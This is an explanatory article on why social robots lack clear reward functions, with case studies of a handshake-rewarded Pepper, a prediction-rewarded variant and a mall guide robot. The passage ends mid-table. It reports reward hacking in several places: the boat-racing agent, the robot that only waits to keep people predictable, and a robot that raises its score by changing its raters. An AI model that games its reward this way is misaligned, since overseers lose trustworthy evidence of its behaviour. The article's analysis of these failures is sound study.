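# Reward specification for social robots: why no clear reward function exists and how learners cope

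## What a reward function is and why social behaviour does not supply one

Reward specification means writing a rule that scores a machine's behaviour with numbers so that the machine can learn from the scores. It is part of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score, and changes how it acts to get higher scores. In a board game, the rule is short and gives points for a win but not for a loss. Social robots, which are machines with bodies that talk to people, guide them, teach them or share a corridor with them, have no ready-made rule like this. People expect these robots to follow norms of behaviour, but nobody knows how to turn those norms into a number for each thing a robot might do.

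### States, actions, rewards and returns

*Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) surveys experiments in which physical robots interacted with real users, and sets out the standard formalism, the Markov decision process. At each time step, the robot is in a state (a woman is two metres away, walking, looking at her phone) and takes an action (wait, wave, speak). The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the robot receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that gives the reward for each state and action. The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy, and the reward is the learner's only evidence of whether a change was an improvement.

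A robot that chased the next number alone would be short-sighted, so the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. If a visitor's thanks are worth 1 point and are discounted over ten steps, they add about 0.03 to the return when γ is 0.7 and about 0.90 when γ is 0.99. Akalin and Loutfi report that robots which take turns with a person commonly use values from 0.7 to 0.95, while values of 0.99 or more seem to suit robots that choose a new action at short intervals throughout a long encounter. By setting γ, a designer therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, how much the end of a conversation matters at its beginning.

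The commonest learning method in the survey is Q-learning. The robot keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s, and corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′, minus the robot's previous estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of this error goes into the new estimate. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, which can take camera images as input. A bandit method is simpler and ignores any effect of the current action on the next state, which is often good enough for choosing between three kinds of joke. All of these methods have to explore by trying actions whose value they do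 not yet know, so a robot that learns while interacting with people will occasionally tell them a bad joke.

None of this machinery determines r. The user has to define the reward function, as Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Sometimes that is easy. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) gives the example of a grid world, a toy maze in which the program loses a point for every step and gains one for reaching the goal. A physical robot's reward can be nearly as simple. Akalin and Loutfi describe an experiment in which Cuayáhuitl had the humanoid robot Pepper play noughts and crosses against people. The reward was highest when the robot had won or was about to win, and lowest when it had lost or was about to lose.

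The same Pepper, placed at the door of a shop, has to decide whether to greet the woman with the phone. If it speaks and she smiles without slowing down, it is unclear whether the greeting succeeded. If it stays silent and she walks on, a program has no event to score, although silence may have been the right choice. Akalin and Loutfi write that the goal is well defined in games, but that in social robotics "the goal is not that clear".

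### Does a reward for good manners exist at all?

Many researchers in the field assume what Richard Sutton named the reward hypothesis, which is that people could express all their goals and purposes as maximising an expected sum of rewards. If the hypothesis holds for social behaviour, a correct reward function for greeting exists and the designer only has to find it.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles over histories. It proves that a reward function and a discount can represent those preferences if and only if five axioms hold. Four come from classical utility theory. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every pair of options. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that mixing both options with the same third option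 leave the preference between them unchanged. Continuity requires that some mix of a good and a bad outcome be exactly as desirable as a middling one. The fifth axiom, which the paper introduces, concerns time. Adding the same event to the start of two histories may weaken the preference between them, by a factor that depends only on that event, but may not reverse it.

Ordinary courtesy violates the fifth axiom. When you meet a colleague, saying hello is better than saying nothing, but if you said hello a minute ago, saying nothing is better. The usual fix is to record the earlier greeting in the state, and Bowling and colleagues describe fixes of this sort for similar counterexamples. Constrained goals, such as "Arrive as early as you can, provided you startle no more than one person a day on average", are harder to fix because they can violate independence and continuity.

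Skalse and Abate (2022) reach a blunter conclusion in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. They prove that some natural tasks with several objectives, with aversion to risk, or with conditions on what is possible cannot be expressed by any reward that is a single number depending only on the current step. The two papers' mathematics conflicts less than their titles suggest, because a task that no such reward can express must break one of the axioms or assumptions. The papers differ on whether such a task still counts as a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the objection that a single number cannot represent goals that people regard as incomparable, as dignity and punctuality may well be.

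Knowing that a reward function exists does little to help the person who has to program a robot. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that the hypothesis is trivially true for anyone who already knows the right action in every state, because one can give +1 for that action and −1 for any other, but a designer who knew this would have no need for learning. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, remark that in many real problems writing a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem, and that a true reward may not exist where results can be judged only by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues does extend to goals held by the designer rather than the learner, with rewards computed from what the designer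 observes. In a greeting, however, the passer-by is the best judge, and neither the robot nor its designer has access to her opinion.

### Difficulties of measurement

A greeting's success depends largely on what the other person made of it, and no sensor records that. A customer can smile at a robot out of politeness while wishing it would go away. Akalin and Loutfi describe signals such as smiles as noisy and indirect, because software has to recognise the expression first and its mistakes become errors in the reward. Human observers are not a reliable substitute either. In an experiment covered by their survey, Churamani and colleagues trained the robot Nico to show facial expressions that fitted a conversation, and independent annotators rated its choices higher than the participants did. The experimenters thought participants might have expressed different emotions from the ones they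 intended.

People's reactions also come late, rarely or never. A shopper given wrong directions may discover the mistake only after leaving the robot, and not return to complain. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that feedback refers to past behaviour, which may be one action or a whole series, and the learner has to work out which. This is called the credit assignment problem. Tseng, Liu and Fu addressed it by modelling people's reaction times with a gamma distribution to connect feedback with earlier actions, and Akalin and Loutfi report that the robot collected more reward as a result. Silence is harder to model because it can mean either that people are content or that they have given up.

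A designer can check a game's reward function by running a million matches overnight and looking at the resulting behaviour. Checking a social robot's reward function in the same way would mean asking a million people how they felt when, for example, the robot interrupted their phone call, which is impossible in practice. Designers could simulate these people instead, and in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested how far such simulations can be trusted. They fitted models of drivers to recordings from German motorways, and models of people handing over an object to demonstrations by 13 pairs, then trained a robot policy against each model. A model's resemblance to the human data did not consistently predict how well the resulting policy performed, and training against the wrong distribution of behaviour could produce a better policy than training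 against the true one.

Driving fast without crashing is also a fairly plain objective. A simulation of a passer-by would have to model her feelings as well as her movements, so a designer who used it to test a greeting reward would be checking one guess against another. Published figures hide the burden of learning from real people. Yu (2026) observes in *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* that researchers routinely describe a method needing 10,000 simulated episodes as needing less data than one that requires 100 human comparisons, although the ranking is reversed for a rehabilitation patient. Better sensors would help partly, by giving a fuller record of what people did, but a simulation has to produce what people would do in front of a robot that behaves differently.

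### Difficulties that perfect sensors would leave

Even if a designer could measure, instantly and without error, what everyone nearby thinks of the robot, they would still lack a reward function.

What counts as proper changes with the person, the culture and the place. A cheerful hello that suits a hotel lobby gives offence at a funeral. Standards vary even for a single robot with a single job. Nejat and Ficocelli's robot Brian reminded people to eat, take a walk, take their medicine and use the bathroom. According to Akalin and Loutfi, one or two reminders were enough for everything except the bathroom, an exception the experimenters attributed to embarrassment. The imaginary device would detect the embarrassment, so some of this variation is a matter of measurement. But the designer would still have to decide which standard to adopt when the guests, the hotel manager and local custom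 disagree. People also do not always accept the purpose that designers had in mind. Song and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, note that members of the public often treat a guide robot as someone to chat with, which makes it difficult to define an objective indicator of success.

Two people standing in front of the robot may want different things from it. A boy wants a third joke while his father wants to catch a train. Keizer and colleagues met the problem with a robot bartender and, as Akalin and Loutfi report, gave each customer i a separate score:

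$$R_i = 350 \times TC_i - 2 \times W_i - TO_i - SP_i$$

Here TC is 1 when the robot has completed the customer's order, W is 1 while the customer is ready to order and the robot is not attending, TO is 1 while service is under way, and SP is the sum of penalties for rudeness, such as turning to somebody else while the customer is still talking. The formula is explicit, but it scores only one customer at a time. Adding the scores lets good service to one customer offset rudeness to another, which judging the robot by its worst score would prevent. Measurement cannot determine which method to use.

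There is no agreed way to weigh courtesy, safety and speed against one another. For example, there is no agreed number of startled visitors that would outweigh a minute saved by a hospital delivery robot. Bowling and colleagues raise the same problem for an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy. Researchers who write navigation rewards have to choose weights anyway, and they choose different ones. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) gives the robot 1 for reaching its goal and subtracts 0.5 for hitting a person. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) gives it 10 and subtracts 20. Suppose these were the only terms, and the robot could either stay put and score zero or make a trip that ends in arrival or a collision. Under the first pair of values,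 the trip has a positive expected reward as long as the chance of a collision is below two in three. Under the second, the limit is one in three. Nobody would defend either limit as a judgement of what a pedestrian is worth. Both reward functions contain other terms, and the values may train good policies, but they do not come from rules of etiquette.

Designers can choose such numbers methodically. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) help a non-expert translate a task's objectives into measurable outcomes, select some of these as reward terms with the help of a causal graph, and fit the weights from preference comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two behaviours. This removes much of the guesswork from choosing the weights. But their test of a good reward function is whether it agrees with a given preference ordering, and for a hospital corridor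 someone must first decide whose ordering to use.

The last difficulty is that a robot changes the people who score it. If museum visitors notice that the robot talks longest to people who wave, they will begin to wave, and a wave will no longer mean what it did when the designer chose to reward it. Yu points out that a Markov decision process assumes an environment with fixed rules, and that successful learning undermines this assumption because the person and the robot adapt to each other. A rising score may then show that the robot has improved, or only that the two have got used to each other. The robot can also raise its score by changing the people who score it, without behaving any better.

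### Where designers get their numbers

Social behaviour does not supply a clear reward function, so designers of social robots reward something they can observe or compute instead. Akalin and Loutfi sort these approaches into three families.

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person provides the reward or guidance about what to do. The survey divides this feedback by channel into explicit feedback, which a person gives directly through buttons, a screen or touch sensors, and implicit feedback, which the robot has to extract from faces, gestures or speech. A listener who tells a joke-telling robot that a joke was "very funny" therefore counts as giving implicit feedback, because she says it aloud. Metz and colleagues report a classification that puts more weight on whether the person gives the feedback consciously, and intention is the better guide to what can go wrong. On that reading,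 explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives the robot on purpose, such as a rating, a key press or the word "good", and implicit feedback is a signal read from what a person does anyway, such as smiling, looking away or leaving. A person may withhold or soften explicit feedback, while implicit feedback takes no effort to give but isn't meant as a score.

The second family consists of internal drives. The robot Maggie, in experiments by Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs, has artificial needs that grow over time. In the general form given by Akalin and Loutfi, well-being is an ideal value minus a weighted sum of the unmet needs, and the reward is the change in well-being from one step to the next. A robot with a need for company then learns to seek people out. This method is convenient because it does not require people to rate the robot, but without ratings it does not check whether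 they enjoy being sought out.

In the third family, the reward comes from the task performance of the robot, the person or both. Tapus and colleagues rewarded a robot coach according to how many exercises its user performed. Here the designer replaces a vague social aim with a countable result that should correlate with it.

Akalin and Loutfi list difficulties common to all the families. People who train a robot get bored and give less feedback over time, praise more readily than they punish, and often cannot tell what the robot has understood. Long sessions tire users and wear out hardware. Social signals change slowly, so informative rewards are sparse. Akalin and Loutfi also observe that when researchers train in simulation and then move to real users, the simulated reward tends to combine several parameters, while the real-world reward generally uses only one, such as the user's feedback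 or a preset number.

### Proxies and what goes wrong with them

Exercise counts and smiles are proxies, measurable signals that designers reward because they cannot measure what they actually want. Rewarding smiles can work if the behaviour that earns the most smiles is also the behaviour the designers wanted. A reward function is misspecified when its highest-scoring behaviour is not what its designers wanted, and a strong learner makes this worse because it is better at finding that behaviour.

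Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe the standard example, in which Clark and colleagues trained a program to drive a boat in a racing game. The program earned the most reward by hitting special targets along the track, so it learned to do that instead of heading for the finish. Similar problems can arise with social robots. Lathuilière and colleagues taught a robot head where to look, with a reward that counted the people in view and gave extra for those who were speaking. They reported good results, but a head rewarded only for the number of people in view might score very well by looking at a poster of a crowd, if its face detector accepted printed faces.

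A failure like that could easily go unnoticed. According to Akalin and Loutfi, the most common way to evaluate these robots is to add up the reward they collect, and a robot that hacks its reward scores very well on that measure. Evidence of good social behaviour has to come from other sources, such as users' later reports or a comparison with a robot that does not adapt.

Each of the eight cases that follow uses a different signal in place of the missing reward: a touch sensor that registers handshakes, a shopper's rating, a trainer's praise, a child's facial expression, a hand-written penalty for coming too close, a reward inferred from the way pedestrians walk, the judgement of a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text), and the approval of users whom the machine can influence. The cases include learning from demonstrations, which the 2021 survey left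 out. Internal drives have no case of their own because a robot's well-being is not a substitute for anyone's opinion of it. The handshake sensor comes first because it is the narrowest of these signals and the easiest to read.

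## A greeting robot rewarded for handshakes

A handshake, unlike most greetings, involves a touch that a cheap sensor can detect. At Osaka University, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues used that touch as the basis for a reward function in *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They put a touch sensor on a Pepper robot's right hand and hid it under a woollen glove. The robot then learned to greet people by trial and error in places such as a cafeteria, a department reception and common rooms. Akalin and Loutfi call the work one of the pioneering uses of deep reinforcement learning in social robotics.

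### Four actions and one sensor

The robot could do four things. It could wait, which meant moving its head at random and making no attempt to engage anyone. It could look towards a person, following them with its head after a sound or a movement had drawn its attention. It could wave and say hello. Or it could raise its right hand and hold it out for a few seconds. If the sensor registered a touch, the robot closed its hand and said "Nice to meet you"; otherwise it lowered its arm. The reward was:

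$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{for an offered hand that somebody touches} \\ -0.1 & \text{for an offered hand that nobody touches} \\ 0 & \text{for waiting, looking or waving} \end{cases}$$

As an example of failure, the paper shows a person photographing the robot while it holds out its hand.

The signal is a narrow proxy. A touch earns 1 point whether the person is delighted or merely polite. *S.E.A.G.R* (2026), which describes a greeting robot design, notes that even a culturally correct greeting may feel inappropriate if it comes too abruptly or from the wrong distance, and the glove detects neither problem. But the sensor is hard to misread, which matters when software has to compute the reward thousands of times.

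### Greeting by day, training at rest

At each step, the state consisted of the last eight greyscale and last eight depth images. The cameras took ten images a second, so the state covered less than a second of history. Two neural networks of the same design, one for each kind of image, estimated each action's Q-value. The program normalised and averaged the two sets of estimates, then chose the action with the highest average, except when it was exploring at random.

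Qureshi and colleagues separated acting from learning because a robot can't pause a person mid-greeting to update its estimates, the way a program learning a video game can pause the game after every move. For about four hours a day the robot greeted people and stored each experience as a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. Then it went to its rest position and training began. The program drew 2,000 stored experiences at random, to break up the correlation between consecutive steps, and worked through them in batches of 25. It repeated this procedure ten times. For each batch, it applied the Q-learning correction with a discount factor of 0.99, but used an older copy of the network to estimate the value of the next state. It updated this copy only once a day so that the target for its estimates did not shift with every correction.

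The high discount factor matters because waving itself always earns 0 and can have value only through a later handshake. If a person walks over and shakes hands one step after the wave, the wave is worth 0.99. With a discount factor of zero, the robot would have had no reason to prefer waving at a distant visitor to ignoring them.

The robot took 13,938 steps in 14 days, fewer than planned, because its wireless internet connection to its computer varied in speed. The experimenters had meant to reduce the share of random actions from 100% to 10% over 28,000 steps. About 55% of the robot's actions were therefore still random by the last day, and the people in the cafeteria never interacted with the robot using its finished policy during training.

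To test the policy, the experimenters collected 560 new scenes. Three volunteers looked at the images from each scene and voted on whether the network had chosen the right action. If the majority objected, they agreed on a better one. The paper reports an accuracy of 95.3%, but this figure counts every scene four times, once for each action, so the network also gets credit for the wrong actions it didn't choose. The majority approved of the network's choice in 90.7% of scenes, which the paper lists as the true positive rate. The two measures differ more for bad policies than for good ones. Belo, Azevedo and colleagues used a measure similar to the paper's accuracy in *Deep Q-network for social robotics using emotional social signals* (2022), and found that a policy choosing at random scored 62%, although it picked the right action only about a quarter of the time.

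Even 90.7% is striking for a robot that learned only from touches and small penalties. In the paper's examples, the network waited when someone was working at a laptop, carrying things or walking away, and it waved to someone coming down the stairs. However, the volunteers saw the network's choice before they voted, which makes agreement easier, and the people the robot had greeted had no vote.

### Five penalties for a refused hand

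Nothing about handshakes determines that a refusal should cost 0.1. Qureshi and colleagues trained five networks with penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and left the rest of the reward function alone. With no penalty, the robot always tried to shake hands, which the paper calls "amiable". With a penalty of 1 it was reluctant to offer its hand at all, which the paper calls "rude". The volunteers' judgements favoured the network with a penalty of 0.1. (The text says that this network had the highest accuracy, but the graph plots the true positive rate.)

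Simple arithmetic explains the pattern. Let p be the chance that somebody takes the hand and c the penalty if nobody does. Offering has an expected immediate reward of p − (1 − p)c, while the other three actions earn 0, so an offer pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty for a failed handshake | Chance of success above which offering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
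| 1 | 50% |

These thresholds can be compared with a result from the group's later work, in which a Pepper that chose its actions at random completed 17% of the handshakes it offered. At that rate, a robot would gain an average of about 0.09 points per offer with a penalty of 0.1, roughly break even with a penalty of 0.2, and lose about a quarter of a point with a penalty of 0.5. The volunteers preferred a penalty low enough that even random offers would have earned a positive reward on average.

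The table ignores future reward, which the robot did not. Suppose that the return the robot can expect afterwards is lower by Δ if it offers its hand now than if it takes the best alternative, perhaps because a hand thrust out too early puts people off. The condition then becomes

$$p > \frac{c + \gamma\Delta}{1+c}$$

If Δ is 0.2, the threshold for a penalty of 0.1 rises from 9% to 27%. If an outstretched hand instead draws people closer, Δ is negative and the threshold falls. The table therefore shows which way each penalty pushes the robot, but not the thresholds the trained networks used.

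The experimenters chose the penalty using the votes of three volunteers. Comparing how much reward each network collected would not have worked, because reducing the penalty raises the score of any robot that sometimes fails, even if its behaviour stays the same. That comparison would always favour a penalty of zero. The votes, rather than the reward function, set the standard for a good greeting, and the experimenters adjusted the penalty until the robot's behaviour came close to that standard, though other volunteers might have wanted it adjusted further.

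It is less clear that 0.1 is better than nearby penalties. The experiment used three judges and trained one network for each penalty. *Show, Attend and Interact* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison with a different network design and 0.1 again came out best, but the training record had the same 13,938 steps. Belo and colleagues report that when they repeated the original training scheme in a simulator, learning was unstable and the reward never settled. Some of the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 could therefore be luck. The harm from extreme penalties is easier to believe because it follows from the arithmetic.

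A designer who takes human judgement as the standard might skip the reward and train the robot on the judgements directly. Schiffmann, Struth and colleagues (2025), in *When to Say "Hi"*, did this with a talking robot head at the Deutsches Museum in Bonn. They watched recordings of 201 visitors approaching it and labelled each moment "wait", "speak" or "listen", depending on what the robot should have done. A classifier trained on these labels matched them 73.6% of the time on 22 recordings not used in training. It did worst on "listen", because a visitor who is about to speak may show it only by a slight movement of the mouth. This is a stricter test than the one in Osaka, since the labels did not depend on what the classifier chose. However, the robot learns its makers' opinion of a good opening and is not corrected by what visitors do next.

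### Shaking the same hand twice

The clearest fault in the handshake reward appeared when people cooperated. If someone shook the robot's hand and stayed where they were, the robot offered its hand again, and after a few seconds people stopped responding. As with the colleague greeted a minute ago, the robot's state would have to include the earlier greeting for it to learn not to repeat it, but the state consists of eight images covering less than a second.

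Qureshi and colleagues proposed adding a memory so that the robot could recognise people it had already met. The robot could then learn that second offers usually fail, but the reward function would still give 1 point for every handshake, including repeats with the same person. By the one-step arithmetic, a robot with a perfect memory and a penalty of 0.1 should keep offering its hand until the chance of a refusal exceeded 91%. Belo and colleagues changed the scoring instead. In their simulator, an episode ended with the first successful handshake, so the robot could not earn more points by repeating it. They also gave a successful wave 0 points, to stop the robot from waving at the same person repeatedly, and subtracted 0.1 for a wave that nobody noticed. Their robot still learned to wave at people who had their backs turned, which human referees found hardly acceptable.

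*Show, Attend and Interact* describes a network that weighted some parts of the image more heavily than others. The robot turned its head and body towards the part with the greatest weight, so that people could see whom it was addressing. Volunteers approved of its choices in 90.5% of scenes, about as often as before. But when the group tested both versions with the public, people took the new robot's hand in 74% of attempts, against 48% for the old one. The new version was no better at choosing actions, but people found its actions easier to respond to. The volunteers could not see this improvement because they were judging recorded scenes.

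The mechanics of a handshake are also still difficult. In *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026), a humanoid brought its hand to within about 15 centimetres of a person's hand in five of ten trials. The person raised a hand first, so the robot did not have to decide whether a handshake was welcome.

### A reward for predicting people

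The handshake reward is also sparse, because three of the four actions always earn nothing. In *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018), Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues replaced it with a reward for predicting what people would do. They reused the 13,938 stored steps instead of sending the robot out to train again.

The new system had two networks. A prediction network took the greyscale images and the robot's action, and estimated the probability of three events at the next step: a handshake, eye contact and a smile. The touch sensor reported the handshake, and image-recognition software reported the other two. The experimenters trained this network to reduce its cross-entropy error,

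$$L = -\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left[e_j \log \hat{e}_j + (1-e_j)\log(1-\hat{e}_j)\right]$$

where e is 1 if event j happened and 0 if it did not, and ê is the predicted probability. A second network chose the actions, as before, but its reward now depended on how many of the three rounded predictions were correct:

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if all three were correct} \\ 0 & \text{if one or two were correct} \\ -0.1 & \text{if none was correct} \end{cases}$$

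Researchers call this type of reward intrinsic motivation because the learner computes it from its own predictions, not from success at an outside task. Most such rewards encourage curiosity. *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications* traces the idea to children who get bored with familiar things and look for new ones. Pepper's reward instead encouraged the robot to seek situations it could already predict.

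Three volunteers again judged both policies' choices on 560 scenes. The group also ran each policy in a public place on one day, for 600 steps during the lunch break.

| | Handshake reward | Prediction reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with volunteers, all scenes | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| Scenes where the robot should wait | 100% | 86% |
| Scenes where it should look | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| Scenes where it should wave | 69.2% | 96.1% |
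| Scenes where it should offer its hand | 98.5% | 100% |
| Offers that ended in a handshake | 48% | 51% |

The paper concludes that the prediction reward leads to more human-like behaviour, but the overall advantage is two percentage points, or about 11 scenes. The handshake-trained network scored 90.7% in the first paper and 94.8% here, so a new round of judging changed the result twice as much as the new reward did. The three-point difference in completed handshakes is no stronger as evidence, since each policy was tested for a single lunchtime. The improvement in waving is too large to dismiss in the same way. It may come from the denser reward, because every wave now produced a prediction to score, whereas under the old reward a wave gained value only if a handshake followed. However, the old policy never disturbed people when the volunteers thought it should have waited, while the new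 one did so in one out of seven such scenes.

The reported scores are hard to reconcile with the prediction network's accuracy. On test scenes the robot had gathered by acting at random, the network got all three events right 88.9% of the time. At that accuracy, 600 random steps should earn more than 500 points under the published formula, but the paper reports 17 points for the random policy and 66 for the trained one. Either the predictions were far worse when the policies were tested, or the experimenters counted something other than what the formula describes. Belo and colleagues say they could not consult the details of the prediction network.

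### Is predictability a substitute for good manners?

A robot that offers its hand only when it can predict the response will spare many people an awkward moment. People who behave well also tend to act in ways whose effects they can predict. In *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization*, Hartwig and Peters (2021) argue that the wish to avoid surprises can explain why people agree on social rules.

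The formula, however, gives the same point for correctly predicting that nothing will happen as for correctly predicting a handshake. A man absorbed in his laptop will predictably ignore an outstretched hand, so offering it to him can score as well as offering it to someone eager to take it. The smile detector makes no difference, because this robot gets no reward for smiles themselves, unlike some tutor and companion robots. An action that reliably made a visitor stop smiling would be rewarded as well as one that reliably made a visitor smile.

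People are easiest to predict when the robot leaves them alone. When the experimenters raised the penalty for wrong predictions to 1, the robot mostly waited, occasionally looked at someone, and avoided waving and offering its hand, since these can change what a person does next. In the experimenters' words, it "hacked the reward function by simply taking the wait action". They tried penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, as they had with handshakes, and the volunteers' judgements again favoured 0.1, so people still had to set the penalty under the new reward.

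Philosophers know this weakness as the dark room objection to the theory that living things act to minimise surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes Peter Godfrey-Smith's version, that anyone who wanted to avoid surprise would stay in a dark room forever. The standard reply, set out in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, is that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and most creatures expect food and water, so they would find a dark room very surprising. Hartwig and Peters likewise measure surprise as distance from a person's goals, and they count fairness and honesty among those goals.

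That reply may save the theory, but it does not help Pepper, whose prediction network learned only what usually happens and had no goals to measure surprise against. A designer could supply goals, for example by scoring the robot against a forecast in which visitors smile and shake hands. But the designer would then have to decide how often visitors should smile and which of them should shake hands, which would again mean writing a reward function for greetings.

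## A shopping-mall guide trained on three different rewards

Visitors' ratings and conversation length are also possible proxies for a good encounter, but different proxies may favour different behaviour. *What you reward is what you learn* reports an experiment in which the same model of robot learned from three different rewards how to talk to people.

The robot was Sota, a childlike humanoid 28 centimetres tall. The experimenters put it next to the floor map on the second and third floors of a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, about eight hours a day, and recorded more than 1,400 encounters. Sota greeted people who came near, gave directions and chatted, using a language model from the GPT-4 family to compose its replies.

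The robot learned only which speaking style to use. It could talk slowly, normally or fast (0.8, 1.2 or 1.6 times the speech software's standard rate), and an instruction to the language model made its answers either concise or detailed. That gave six styles, and the robot picked one at the start of each encounter.

### Thompson sampling

Choosing between styles without knowing which works best is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler who can find out which of several machines pays best only by playing them. Every play on a poor machine wastes money, but a gambler who settles too soon on a decent machine may never discover a better one. In the mall, each style corresponded to a machine and each encounter to a play, and the reward was either 1 or 0.

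The experimenters used Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that was first meant for clinical trials. For each style, the robot keeps a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible every success rate from 0 to 100% is, given the results so far. Two numbers, α and β, fix the shape of the curve. After an encounter with reward r, the robot updates the style it used:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + (1 - r)$$

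A success therefore adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. The mean of the curve is α/(α + β), and the curve narrows as the two numbers grow.

Suppose the reward is 1 when a visitor ends the conversation with a goodbye or a thank-you. The robot can start from Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates as equally plausible. In the mall, the normal-concise style succeeded in four of its first five encounters under this reward, which gives Beta(5, 2) and a mean of 71%. The distribution becomes Beta(5, 3), with a mean of 62.5%, if the next visitor leaves without a word, or Beta(6, 2), with a mean of 75%, if she says thank you.

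To choose a style, the robot draws one random success rate from each of the six curves and uses the style with the highest draw. A style that has rarely been tried has a wide curve, so it sometimes produces a high draw and gets tried again. In an example from Russo and colleagues, two well-tested options have success rates near 60% and 40%, and a third, barely tested option also appears to be near 40%. Thompson sampling picks the 60% option about 82% of the time, the barely tested one about 18% of the time, and the well-tested 40% option almost never.

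A bad start can still be hard to overcome. Under the goodbye reward, the fast-detailed style failed in its first five encounters, which left it with a Beta(1, 6) distribution. At that point, its draw had a 1 in 132 chance of beating the draw from normal-concise, and to be chosen it also had to beat the draws from four other styles.

### Three definitions of success

The experimenters ran the learning procedure separately with each of these rewards:

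- Rating: 1 if the visitor gave the encounter at least 6 out of 7 on a tablet afterwards.
- Closing: 1 if the conversation ended with a farewell, thanks or both.
- Turns: 1 if the conversation had at least two turns, meaning that the visitor answered the robot's greeting, the robot replied and the visitor spoke again.

The rating is explicit feedback, while the other two rewards are implicit, since people say thank you or keep talking for their own reasons. A good encounter can leave the robot with neither implicit reward, as when a man asks where the toilets are, hears the answer and hurries off with the help he wanted.

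Three of the experimenters watched each encounter on a live video feed and pressed "Success" or "Failure" according to criteria they had set beforehand, and the majority decided the reward. Software did not detect the closings or count the turns. The criteria leave little room for opinion, but the judges could presumably tell from the robot's speed and wordiness roughly which style they were scoring.

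The experimenters counted a rating of 5 as a failure, even though it is above the middle of the seven-point scale. Ratings had run high in the group's earlier field studies, so a threshold of 5 would have made most encounters successes, and a reward that is nearly always 1 gives the learner little information about which style is better. With the threshold at 6, 57% of encounters in the rating run succeeded. The experimenters chose the threshold for how well it divided visitors, so it does not mark the point at which people become satisfied.

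People often rate conversational machines too highly. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) examined 3,608 conversations between Amazon Alexa customers and a prize-winning chatbot. Customers had given 44% of them the top score of 5, but an expert who reviewed 50 of these top-rated conversations gave 27 a lower score. People who train robots with praise show a similar positive bias, which also affects language models rewarded by user reactions.

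Moving the threshold corrects for raters' general generosity, but not for differences between raters. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (2022) found that more agreeable people give conversational agents higher ratings, so a 6 from one visitor may mean the same as a 4 from another. Small differences in ratings are also unreliable. Liang and colleagues asked experts to compare pairs of conversations, and the experts disagreed with the users' order 45% of the time when the users' ratings were one point apart. In the mall, one point separated a success from a failure. These errors should average out over hundreds of visitors, because the robot chose its style without knowing who would be generous, but they matter more for a style that few visitors rated.

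A threshold may also become outdated. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' ratings of sellers rose substantially in five online marketplaces. Filippas and colleagues attribute the inflation to raters who do not want to harm the seller, so they give "above average" scores, which raise the average further. An earlier working paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), estimated that lower standards accounted for at least 35–45% of the rise in one marketplace, and found that raters were candid when their feedback was private. Visitors to the mall had no seller to protect, though some people may feel reluctant to give a low score to a small, childlike robot standing in front of them.

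### What the robot learned

The table shows how often the robot tried each style under each reward, and how often the style succeeded.

| Style | Rating: tries | Rating: success | Closing: tries | Closing: success | Turns: tries | Turns: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 44 | 40.9% | 96 | 33.3% | 198 | 59.6% |
| Slow, detailed | 39 | 48.7% | 9 | 0% | 8 | 25.0% |
| Normal, concise | 98 | 63.3% | 148 | 39.2% | 99 | 55.6% |
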